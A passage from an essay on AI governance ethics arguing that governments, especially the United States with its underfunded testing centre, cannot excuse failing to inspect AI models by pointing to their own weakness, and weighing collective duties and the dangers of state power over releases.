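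International bodies could give countries such as Australia information that they cannot obtain alone. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, the agency reports it to member states and the United Nations Security Council, and those governments decide what to do. An AI agency would probably work similarly. Its inspectors would be responsible for a poor inspection, but if governments ignored a good one, dozens of them would share responsibility and each could blame the others. Setting up such an agency would also take years, and the American administration opposes global regulation. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, but it is much more modest and includes no other countries.

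### Whether weakness is an excuse

A government is not excused for failing to inspect models just because it has no inspectors. A lifeguard who lets a child drown because she never learned to swim is still to blame, since she should have learned or turned down the job. Governments cannot turn down the job of protecting their people, so they have to develop the capacity to do it.

The strength of this argument depends on why a government cannot act. Congress could give CAISSI as much money as Britain gives its institute, and the cost would be trivial in a federal budget of trillions of dollars. The administration also knew about the problem. In January, Trump's own science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April the same administration removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June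 it told the centre to stop publishing. The American government's lack of capacity is largely a choice, so it excuses very little.

Officials have a better excuse for not knowing something if nobody can yet find it out. But they can still be to blame for allowing a test that was safe only if somebody could predict what the model would do.

Australia has a different excuse, because it cannot order a company in California to stop a test. It could act only with others, and the countries that depend on American and Chinese models are an unorganised group. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that such a group cannot have a duty, because it cannot make decisions, but each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Frank Hindriks reaches a similar conclusion in *The Duty to Join Forces* (2019), which argues that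 people who cannot prevent a harm alone may have to approach others, persuade them to help, and then do their part in a coordinated effort.

Both philosophers wrote mainly about individuals, but governments can approach one another much more easily than strangers on a beach can. Australia could propose that a group of countries buy AI only from developers that report break-ins to all of them within 72 hours. The group could also share the cost of a testing institute that no member could afford alone. If other governments refused, Australia would have a good excuse for the failure, much better than if it had never asked.

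The argument also applies inside a legislature. A single member of Congress cannot fund CAISSI, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who drafted the Great American AI Act, have not managed to do so together. On Hindriks's view, they have at least done part of what they owe by drafting the bill and looking for allies, unlike members who privately think the centre needs more money but wait for somebody else to propose it.

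These duties have limits. Building capacity takes money and attention that a government could spend on other things, and a poor country may reasonably prioritize clean water over model testing. A duty to persuade others also weakens as the chance of persuading them falls. But neither limit applies to the United States, which is rich and already has authority over most of the leading developers.

### The dangers of a stronger state

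A government with the power to inspect any model and stop any release could abuse that power. It might punish a company for its politics or demand models that help it watch its critics. Ball observes that people with quite different political views object to anyone having absolute control over AI, and he wants governance to achieve only "a modicum of order".

Events in 2026 give this worry some support. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, partly because it disliked Anthropic, his former employer. The government later used export controls against Anthropic's models while largely ignoring its own testers. It may have had good security reasons for the controls, but the tests are unpublished, so the public cannot tell whether the decision was based on security or on hostility to Anthropic.

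In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told AP that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is possible, and the British institute seems to have benefited from its links to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer advises on AI. But the British institute still publishes research. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

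The American government stopped the release of Anthropic's models while its testing office, CAISSI, had almost no money and no authority. Keeping CAISSI underfunded did not prevent the government from using its power, but it meant that the officials who used it knew less. This counts against the view, held by some people who fear a stronger state, that a weak one is safer.

Some parts of governance capacity are also easier to abuse than others. Testers who publish their results give a government little power to bully anyone, and their work helps courts, journalists and other countries as well as the government that pays them. The power to stop a release is much easier to abuse, so it needs a written standard, reasons that the company can challenge in court, and a decision-maker outside the president's office. Where people distrust their government, a country could start by funding published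 tests, which Congress could do without giving any official new power over a developer.
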